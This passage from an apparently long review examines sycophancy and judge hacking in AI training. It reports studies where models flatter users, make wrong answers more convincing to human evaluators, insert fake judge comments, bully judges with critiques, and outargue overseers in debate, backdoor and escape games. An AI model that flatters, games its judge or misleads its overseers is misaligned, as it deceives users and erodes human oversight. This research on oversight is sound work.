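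These models had to reply with a single letter. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) shows that limiting how much a model can write can greatly affect how it responds to a challenge. Lee told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The objection contained no information about the answer, so the improvement came from the model checking its own work.

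Lee's rule, which follows from the formula in the first section, is that an objection helps if the model's starting accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B with long replies started at 66%, below its threshold of about 76%.

### Why training only for resistance produces stubbornness

Making a model less willing to change its answer can protect its right answers, but it can also stop the model from correcting wrong ones. Lee tested this by altering the model's internal activity and having it answer straight away. In Qwen3-4B, a strong enough change stopped the model from abandoning right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 14% to 1.5%, and its accuracy stayed the same. The intervention had reduced a general tendency to change answers, including wrong ones.

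Training can go wrong in the same way. If every training example rewards a model for keeping its answer under pressure, the model can succeed by always refusing to change, without working out whether the other side is right. When half of the examples reward changing the answer, always keeping it or always changing it fails half the time, and the model does better by comparing the two answers.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* produced such examples by having two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several possible replies, and the conversation continued separately from each one. A reply scored a point if it contained the right answer, plus a point for every right answer in the conversations that continued from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. The table shows the results for two sizes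 of Llama 3.1 in conversations where the other speaker was wrong half the time.

| Training | 8B model: resisted a wrong answer | 8B model: accepted a right answer | 70B model: resisted a wrong answer | 70B model: accepted a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | 55% | 62% |
| Only to accept | 28% | 57% | 42% | 66% |
| Only to resist | 55% | 19% | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 62% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

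Training the larger model only to resist persuasion did not make it more resistant on average, and in some runs it learned to refuse to answer. Asking the larger model whether it was sure had lowered its accuracy from 73% to 40%, but after balanced training its accuracy stayed at 73%.

Balanced training also made it matter less which model spoke first. When the untrained 70B model discussed questions with the 8B model, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the 70B model spoke first, because the 8B model then tended to talk it out of right answers. After the 70B model was given balanced training, the pair did about equally well in either order.

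To find out what the 8B model had learned, the researchers tried to predict when it would change its answer. They could do so with 96% accuracy from the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Knowing whether the alternative was correct did not significantly improve the predictions. Switching answers based on these probabilities works well on trivia questions, since a model often recognises a right answer that it failed to produce. But an overseer facing a more capable system may find a false answer more plausible than the true one, and a judge trained in this way would then switch to the false answer.

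## What happens when a model is trained to win the judge's approval

The models in the last section were never trained to win over the AI judges they argued in front of. A model that is trained to win a judge's approval can learn to persuade, even if its developers wanted only correct or helpful answers. When the judges are people who like to hear that they are right, the model may learn sycophancy.

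### What human raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer. Developers had used human feedback to train all five, so the researchers looked there for a cause.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win, other things being equal, and this was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning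 by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Another test used 266 misconceptions to check whether the reward model behind Claude 2 scored agreement above truth. For each misconception, the model scored one answer that convincingly agreed with it and one that corrected it. The agreeable answer scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because each agreeable answer was the best of 4,096 drafts and the corrections gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

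Some kinds of sycophancy grew when Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts reduced others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Yao and colleagues later found the same in open models.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that raters are the main cause. It points out that agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. In the Anthropic comparisons, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of about 11 points. The gap was 9 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and less than 2 points in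 Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

Part of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because the gap was often largest when the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So it seems to matter a good deal who does the rating and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these comparisons, so they can't say how much sycophancy a gap of a few points would produce.

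### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

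The checks before release also failed. Automated tests of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. User approval was both a reward in training and evidence for release, so the user trial had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

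### What sycophancy does to the person judging

A sycophantic answer can also change the judgment of the person rating it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 advice-seeking posts from an online forum where members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

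The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was willing to disagree. After a single conversation, those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants still rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Telling people whether a reply came from an AI or a person did not detectably change its effect on their judgment.

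If developers use these ratings as a reward, training will favour the answers that distorted people's judgment. The raters would have no reason to complain, because they left the conversation more confident that they were right. Hired raters with no stake in the conflict should be less prone to this, but Sharma and colleagues' raters had no stake in the misconceptions and still sometimes preferred answers that endorsed them.

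Sycophancy now varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that the model should not simply accept. The share of replies that wrongly went along with the claim ranged from 0.2% to 48%. It averaged 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Placing a short profile of the user before the message made every model more sycophantic, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The lowest rates show that developers can nearly eliminate this kind of sycophancy, at least on a test of single messages. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so it doesn't cover any released since.

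### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval also makes wrong answers more convincing, which is harder to spot. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and nothing in their training or instructions told them to mislead anyone.

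In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of such arguments and the other to general votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest available tests, a check similar to how people had evaluated programs in a pilot study.

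They then hired people to judge the answers from before and after training. The 35 people who judged the reading task could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

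| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

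The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the last column only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that it compares wrong answers to the same questions.

The evaluators weren't careless. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers.

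Before training, the model already invented evidence, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model occasionally switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its false evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% of the full set for the earlier version.

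Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it was little better than guessing. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss persuasion that a model learns as an unintended result of training.

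The experiment used models that are weak by today's standards, and stronger ones might have responded to the same rewards by solving more of the problems. The evaluators were also short of time, and a reward for passing two simple tests encourages programs that pass only those two. But the increase also appeared with rewards fitted to real human judgments, including some from people who had no time limit.

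### When the judge is an AI

An AI judge's instructions can lead it to reward flattery of the user, even though the judge has no self-image to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that endorsed the user's views, and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

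They trained a small model on each rubric, and others on rubrics that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original rubrics wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen the 20 qualities because they were likely to produce it. Twenty qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.

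Training can also teach a model to exploit judge errors unrelated to the rubric. Adding an opponent might prevent this. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model by having it debate itself, and judges became more accurate. But their debaters argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers.

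Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in August 2026, using competition mathematics, where they could compare every answer with a known solution. They trained a model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during the experiment. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

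In the version without a critic, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward, r, was the share of verdicts in her favour. In the debate version, a second copy of the model, Bob, read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge decided. Bob's reward was 1 − r, so if six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Alice and Bob shared weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model learned both roles at once. Both could reason privately before writing anything the judge would see.

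The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but not to train these two versions. They trained a third version with the correct answers as the reward, to estimate how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

### How the judge's verdicts came apart from the truth

Kenton and colleagues measured how closely the verdicts tracked the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like macro-F1, stops a judge from scoring well by approving everything:

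MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. A score of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.73. If the model learns to be more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the judge might accept 74 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The approval rate rises from 75% to 94%, but the coefficient falls to 0.34. A developer who didn't know which answers were right would see only the rise in approval.

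This is roughly what happened without a critic. Alice's reward kept rising while the coefficient steadily fell, and her accuracy on new problems rose to a peak and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Declines |
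| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% | Holds roughly steady |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Holds roughly steady |

Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap. That is 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the peak with the judge alone and the peak with correct answers. The percentage sounds more impressive than the gain, and it depends on a single training run with correct answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, the figure would have been about 37%.

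The researchers put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.9%, based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The fall in accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer would need correct answers to notice it and stop training at 72.6%. Anyone who had those answers could use them as the reward and wouldn't need the judge. In practice, a developer would probably keep training as the reward rose and end up with a worse model than the table suggests.

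### What the model learned to do

Without a critic, Alice used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. She also added comments as if from the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

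These habits work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps only with some. That may explain another of the researchers' findings. When they trained Alice on correct answers, her reward was much higher on problems she had practised than on new ones. When they trained her on the judge's verdicts, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that skill at convincing the judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at solving problems. Training on a few problems where persuasion is rewarded could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

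With Bob as a critic, Alice still took shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks. Bob often pointed out steps she had really skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. In most runs, he was instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he lost his reward when he admitted that Alice was right. He ended up behaving the same way as a version of Bob instructed to argue against her.

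Rewards also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. Alice's accuracy started very low under this instruction, but training raised it to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was still the easiest way to earn approval. This is a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to train away than a goal a model has learned.

In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob's honesty doesn't matter much, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case he can whether or not the client is guilty. If his attacks succeed more often against wrong solutions than right ones, Alice learns to produce right ones.

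Simpler alternatives to a trained critic did not work. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Asking Alice to write in short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a faster decline. In early trials, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

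Bob performed well only because the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without this limit, the critiques grew longer and longer. The judge was biased towards longer arguments, so Bob won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed.

If a critic persuades the judge to reject nearly every solution, right and wrong ones earn about the same reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't teach the model to favour the right ones.

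Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. His private reasoning had no limit, so he could still search for errors just as thoroughly. All three limits gave similar results. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy held up.

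A length limit removes the advantage Bob gained by writing more and forces him to choose his best point. Writing more can sway people too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI lost its lead over expert persuaders once it had to write at their length and speed.

The drawback is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. If Bob can't make a judge understand a subtle flaw, Alice may learn that subtle flaws go unpenalized. Competition problems may understate this drawback, because a critic can often identify a wrong step in one sentence. A flaw in a long piece of research might depend on several assumptions that the critic would have to explain first.

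Limits also don't stop every kind of bluster. Even within them, Kenton and colleagues found Bob writing in capital letters and insisting that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They believe that, with current models and rules, a trained critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it. Their results therefore support debate only when it is combined with a limit on what reaches the judge.

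Even an honest critic might struggle to persuade this judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train Bob. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for him to learn from, or changed its verdicts too rarely.

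### Critics who learned to object to everything

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critics did learn to hack the judge. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems, mostly with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, and with the Llama judge it rose more than without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language.

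In debates with four turns, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then condemn it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed the trend towards rejecting correct solutions but did not prevent it.

A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse, as happened here, if the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these rates to 30% and 5%. If 80% of solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 86% to 43%. But a right solution goes from being three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one to six times as likely, so training still rewards the proposer for being right. Errors of this kind can leave training intact but make the verdicts useless for a safety review, where someone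 has to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

The two studies differ in several ways that might explain their results:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave the model room to improve | Mostly within the model's ability at the start |
| Model's reasoning | Not shortened for the experiment | Capped at 768 tokens |
| Length of critiques | At most 150 words | Up to several hundred words |
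| Runs with a critic | Four in the main comparison | One run of each version in the main comparison |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the first two. They think Wells and colleagues had to hold their model back artificially because the problems were too easy for it. A critic that can find few real errors may have no better way to win than to exaggerate. The length of the critiques seems at least as important, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic also dominated the game when it had no length limit. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also had it in their main experiment. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

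It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. In a small experiment on ten programming questions, Gould and colleagues (2026) found that adding a critic made the selected answers more accurate, but that optimising the critic as well added little. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that critics that did not learn were no help. The results may differ because Gould and colleagues chose among many drafts and did not train a model.

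### Judges that reason before they rule

Using a better judge might seem simpler than adding a critic. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring an answer with judges that score it immediately. This team is separate from the two other Liu teams, which ran the quiz and the detective debates. Liu, Yu and colleagues treated the verdicts of a large model, gpt-oss-120B, as the truth, trained smaller judges to imitate them, and used those judges to train other models on general requests such as creative writing.

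Models trained by the judges that didn't reason soon learned to exploit them, and their scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120B fell. Models trained by reasoning judges continued to score well with gpt-oss-120B. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these models had learned to deceive AI judges in general, including gpt-oss-120B and GPT-4.1, which scores a popular public benchmark. One of these models, with only eight billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of that benchmark's creative writing comparisons and ranked above several leading models of the time.

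The researchers had already added instructions to guard against answers designed to trick the judge. Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because after training the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120B almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, even though they produced very different models.

### What mathematics cannot show

Kenton and colleagues could detect hacking as it happened because they used competition mathematics, where the correct answers are known. On contested questions, such as whether a policy is fair or a research plan is promising, nobody has the correct answers needed to calculate the coefficient. A developer would see the reward rise but couldn't tell whether the answers were getting better or only more persuasive.

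In mathematics, a critic can also settle the argument by pointing to a single false step, which the judge can check without weighing it against anything else. Almost any answer to a contested question is open to true objections, so a critic that is always rewarded for attacking would keep finding them, and the judge would have to decide how much each one mattered. Bob already exploited ambiguous wording in mathematics problems, and contested questions would give him far more of it. The judge in this experiment could also solve two thirds of the problems without help, so it often had its own answer to compare with Alice's.

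The mathematics task was harder than it needed to be because the judge ruled only on the final answer. As in Elasky and colleagues' pilot debates, an error in the reasoning didn't settle the verdict, so the judge might have had to solve the problem again. Debates about the quality of the reasoning would avoid this but would be harder to score.

The experiment also didn't measure whether debate makes a model more honest in general or less likely to pursue a hidden goal. Kenton and colleagues note that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. They are counting on being able to start with models that have no tendency to collude, and to train them before one can develop.

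One proposal for extending debate training to contested questions is to use a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. The study of reasoning judges shows how this could fail, since its models deceived the judge that was meant to reveal hacking. The researchers discovered the deception by reading the answers, but reading isn't a dependable safeguard either. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were misled even though they read every answer they approved, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's work can be misled too.

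## Whether the capability gap or the judge's own skill matters more

When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further, the model learned to hack it sooner. Weakening a judge both widens the capability gap and causes the judge to make more mistakes, so either change could explain the result.

If resistance to persuasion depends mainly on the capability gap, AI systems will eventually outargue any overseer that doesn't improve as fast as they do. If it depends mainly on the judge's own skill, a good enough judge might resist persuasion by much stronger systems. To find out which matters more, researchers have to vary the overseer and the overseen system separately.

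### Rating both sides

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had up to 14 language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop another model. The models played both roles by following instructions, with no training for the games.

The researchers scored the results with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

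1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead raises the stronger side's chance to about 91%. In each game, every model had one rating as overseer and another as the overseen system. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected that, as general ability increased, a game rating would stay flat while models were too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once extra ability no longer helped.

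Whether the gap or the overseer's own skill matters more depends on the slopes of the rising parts, which show how much each side gains from extra general ability. If both sides gain equally, the overseer's chances depend only on the gap. If the overseen system gains nothing, the overseer's chances depend only on its own ability. If the overseen system gains more, the overseer's chances get worse as both sides improve, even if the gap stays the same.

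| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen system's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden enemy in a group | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Judging a debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Finding a backdoor (a hidden flaw) in code | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a role-play | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

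The debate and escape games fit the view that the overseer's skill matters more than the capability gap. However, debaters' ratings may have stayed flat as models got stronger because the stronger model argued both sides, so its improvements cancelled out. A single persuader with no opponent might have gained more. In the code game, stronger models did much better against overseers, but this was because they produced more working backdoors. These backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those from weaker models.

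The success rates are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and no overseer faced a system 400 points above it. In debate, 51.7% is barely better than guessing. In the other games, the estimated chance of success falls close to zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, according to the researchers' post, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*.

### Chains of overseers

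These estimates already assume that the overseer can use a chain of intermediate models when that helps. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar plan for safety research, in which each generation of AI agents provides evidence that the next is not scheming. The hope is that each step will be small enough to manage.

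The chain holds only if every link holds. If five links each hold with probability 0.9 and fail independently, the chain holds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With ten such links, the probability is about 0.35. For a five-link chain to be 99% reliable, each link has to be about 99.8% reliable.

Adding links narrows the gap at each step but creates more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues worked out when the trade is worthwhile. In their simplest case, general ability helps both sides equally, and the overseer has an advantage of A points over an equally able opponent. If n equal steps cover a total gap of D points, the chain holds with probability

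(1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^(−n)

The table shows the results for a total gap of 800 points.

| Links | Overseer has no advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

A chain therefore helps only when the task favours the overseer, and then only up to a point. Otherwise, extra links make matters worse.

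Multiplying the probabilities is unreliable when the links share a weakness or when one failure makes the next more likely. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies could make errors compound or shrink. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be more correlated than human researchers' errors, because the agents share weights, data and training methods. Using a different company's model for some links may not solve this, since *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers also make correlated errors.

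A shared weakness can make the chain more reliable than the multiplication suggests. Suppose the only danger is a single blind spot that has a 10% chance of affecting all five links. The chain then holds 90% of the time, not 59%. But when it fails, every link fails, and no later model detects the mistake.

Errors that build up along the chain are more worrying. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that revising an evaluator on previously selected outputs can reinforce its blind spots from one round to the next. It also cites evidence that a model can pass on a trait through training data that never mentions it. If the first link is 90% reliable and each later link is 5 percentage points less reliable than the one before, all five links hold only 32% of the time. A developer who tested only the first link and assumed the rest were as reliable would expect 59%.

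### Small models trained against many judges

Engels and colleagues' models never learned from the overseer's verdicts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward came from an AI judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer, and gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge.

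At the start, the models solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. Average accuracy on these problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any combination, and it fell sharply under weaker judges. Yet the judges accepted a growing share of the answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this. The table shows the results for the smaller model after 150 training steps.

| Judge | How often it first scored a right answer above a wrong one | Answers it accepted, start to end | Model's final accuracy | Resistance the judge lost |
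|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.0% | 68% to 100% | 9% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 75.9% | 62% to 100% | 2% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2% | 60% to 91% | 11% | 83% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 82.9% | 59% to 94% | 21% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 60% to 88% | 30% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.4% | 57% to 91% | 25% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5% | 47% to 58% | 33% | 37% |

The last column measures the depth of the hacking, averaged over the last 50 of these steps. A judge that rejected 80% of wrong answers at first and 20% later would have lost 75% of its resistance.

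Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones generally lost less. Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between this skill and the depth of hacking was −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the capability gap was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. But with so few combinations, Wang could not establish that skill was the better predictor. Size did not reliably predict resistance either, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost between 37% and 85%.

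Wang also chose two comparisons in advance, using only judges from the Qwen2.5 family, to test what determines how quickly a model hacks its judge. The gap here is the judge's lead over the model, calculated as the log-odds of the judge's skill minus the log-odds of the model's accuracy. If the gap determines the speed, a model should take at least as long to hack a judge with a larger lead as one with a smaller lead.

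| Comparison | Judge | Model in training | Judge's lead | Steps until the judge lost half its resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3B | 0.5B | 2.40 | 26 |
| First | 7B | 1.5B | 1.49 | 90 |
| Second | 1.5B | 0.5B | 1.76 | 19 |
| Second | 3B | 1.5B | 0.99 | 37 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over the model gave way sooner. That judge was also the less skilled of the two, as one would expect if a judge's own skill determines how soon it gives way. Wang's measure of the lead is somewhat awkward because it compares skill at checking answers with skill at producing them. But the judges that gave way sooner also had the larger leads when measured by the ratio of the judge's parameters to the model's.

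The main weakness is that 11 of the 12 combinations used a judge at least as large as the model, whereas scalable oversight is about judges who are less capable. In the exception, the 1.5B model did not hack a 0.6B judge any sooner than it hacked a 1.5B judge from another family. However, the smaller judge could solve almost as many problems as the model (58.5% against 61%), so there was hardly any capability gap to test.

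Each combination also had only two to four training runs, all on the same kind of problem. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller model's rose by only 2.2, which could be chance. The judges may therefore not have caused the smaller model's failures to improve, though they probably caused the collapses in its accuracy.

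These models were not sophisticated persuaders either. In a sample of 220 wrong answers that the judges had accepted, 127 set the problem up incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic error. One added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, and even the best judge accepted it. A much more capable model might find weaknesses in the judges that neither of these models could.

### When the overseen system improves

Better evidence comes from models that nobody trained against a judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had each of 15 models check answers from all 15. With the checker held fixed, wrong answers from stronger models were much harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently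 from it.

Better judges were more accurate overall, but skill helped little on hard problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The same judge also did far worse against stronger systems, although they weren't trying to mislead it, which is strong evidence against the view that only the judge's skill matters.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the size of both the writer and the judge during training, though not in every combination. The writers produced stories, and a separate 32B model served as the standard of quality. Larger judges generally produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. But when the judges reasoned before ruling, the largest writer reached its best quality after about 130 steps and then declined. The next largest peaked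 at around 320, and the two smallest were still near their best at about 460. The largest may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, although larger writers did better when the judges gave only a verdict.

The same experiments show that a judge's skill is hard to measure in advance. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test, but in seven of eight comparisons they trained a worse writer than judges that did not reason. A more accurate judge may also share the errors of a weaker one. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts, with their reasoning suppressed. The models' approval of their own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while their accuracy stayed at 20%. Larger judges and judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers, and using a stronger judge did not solve the problem.

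### An experiment that could settle it

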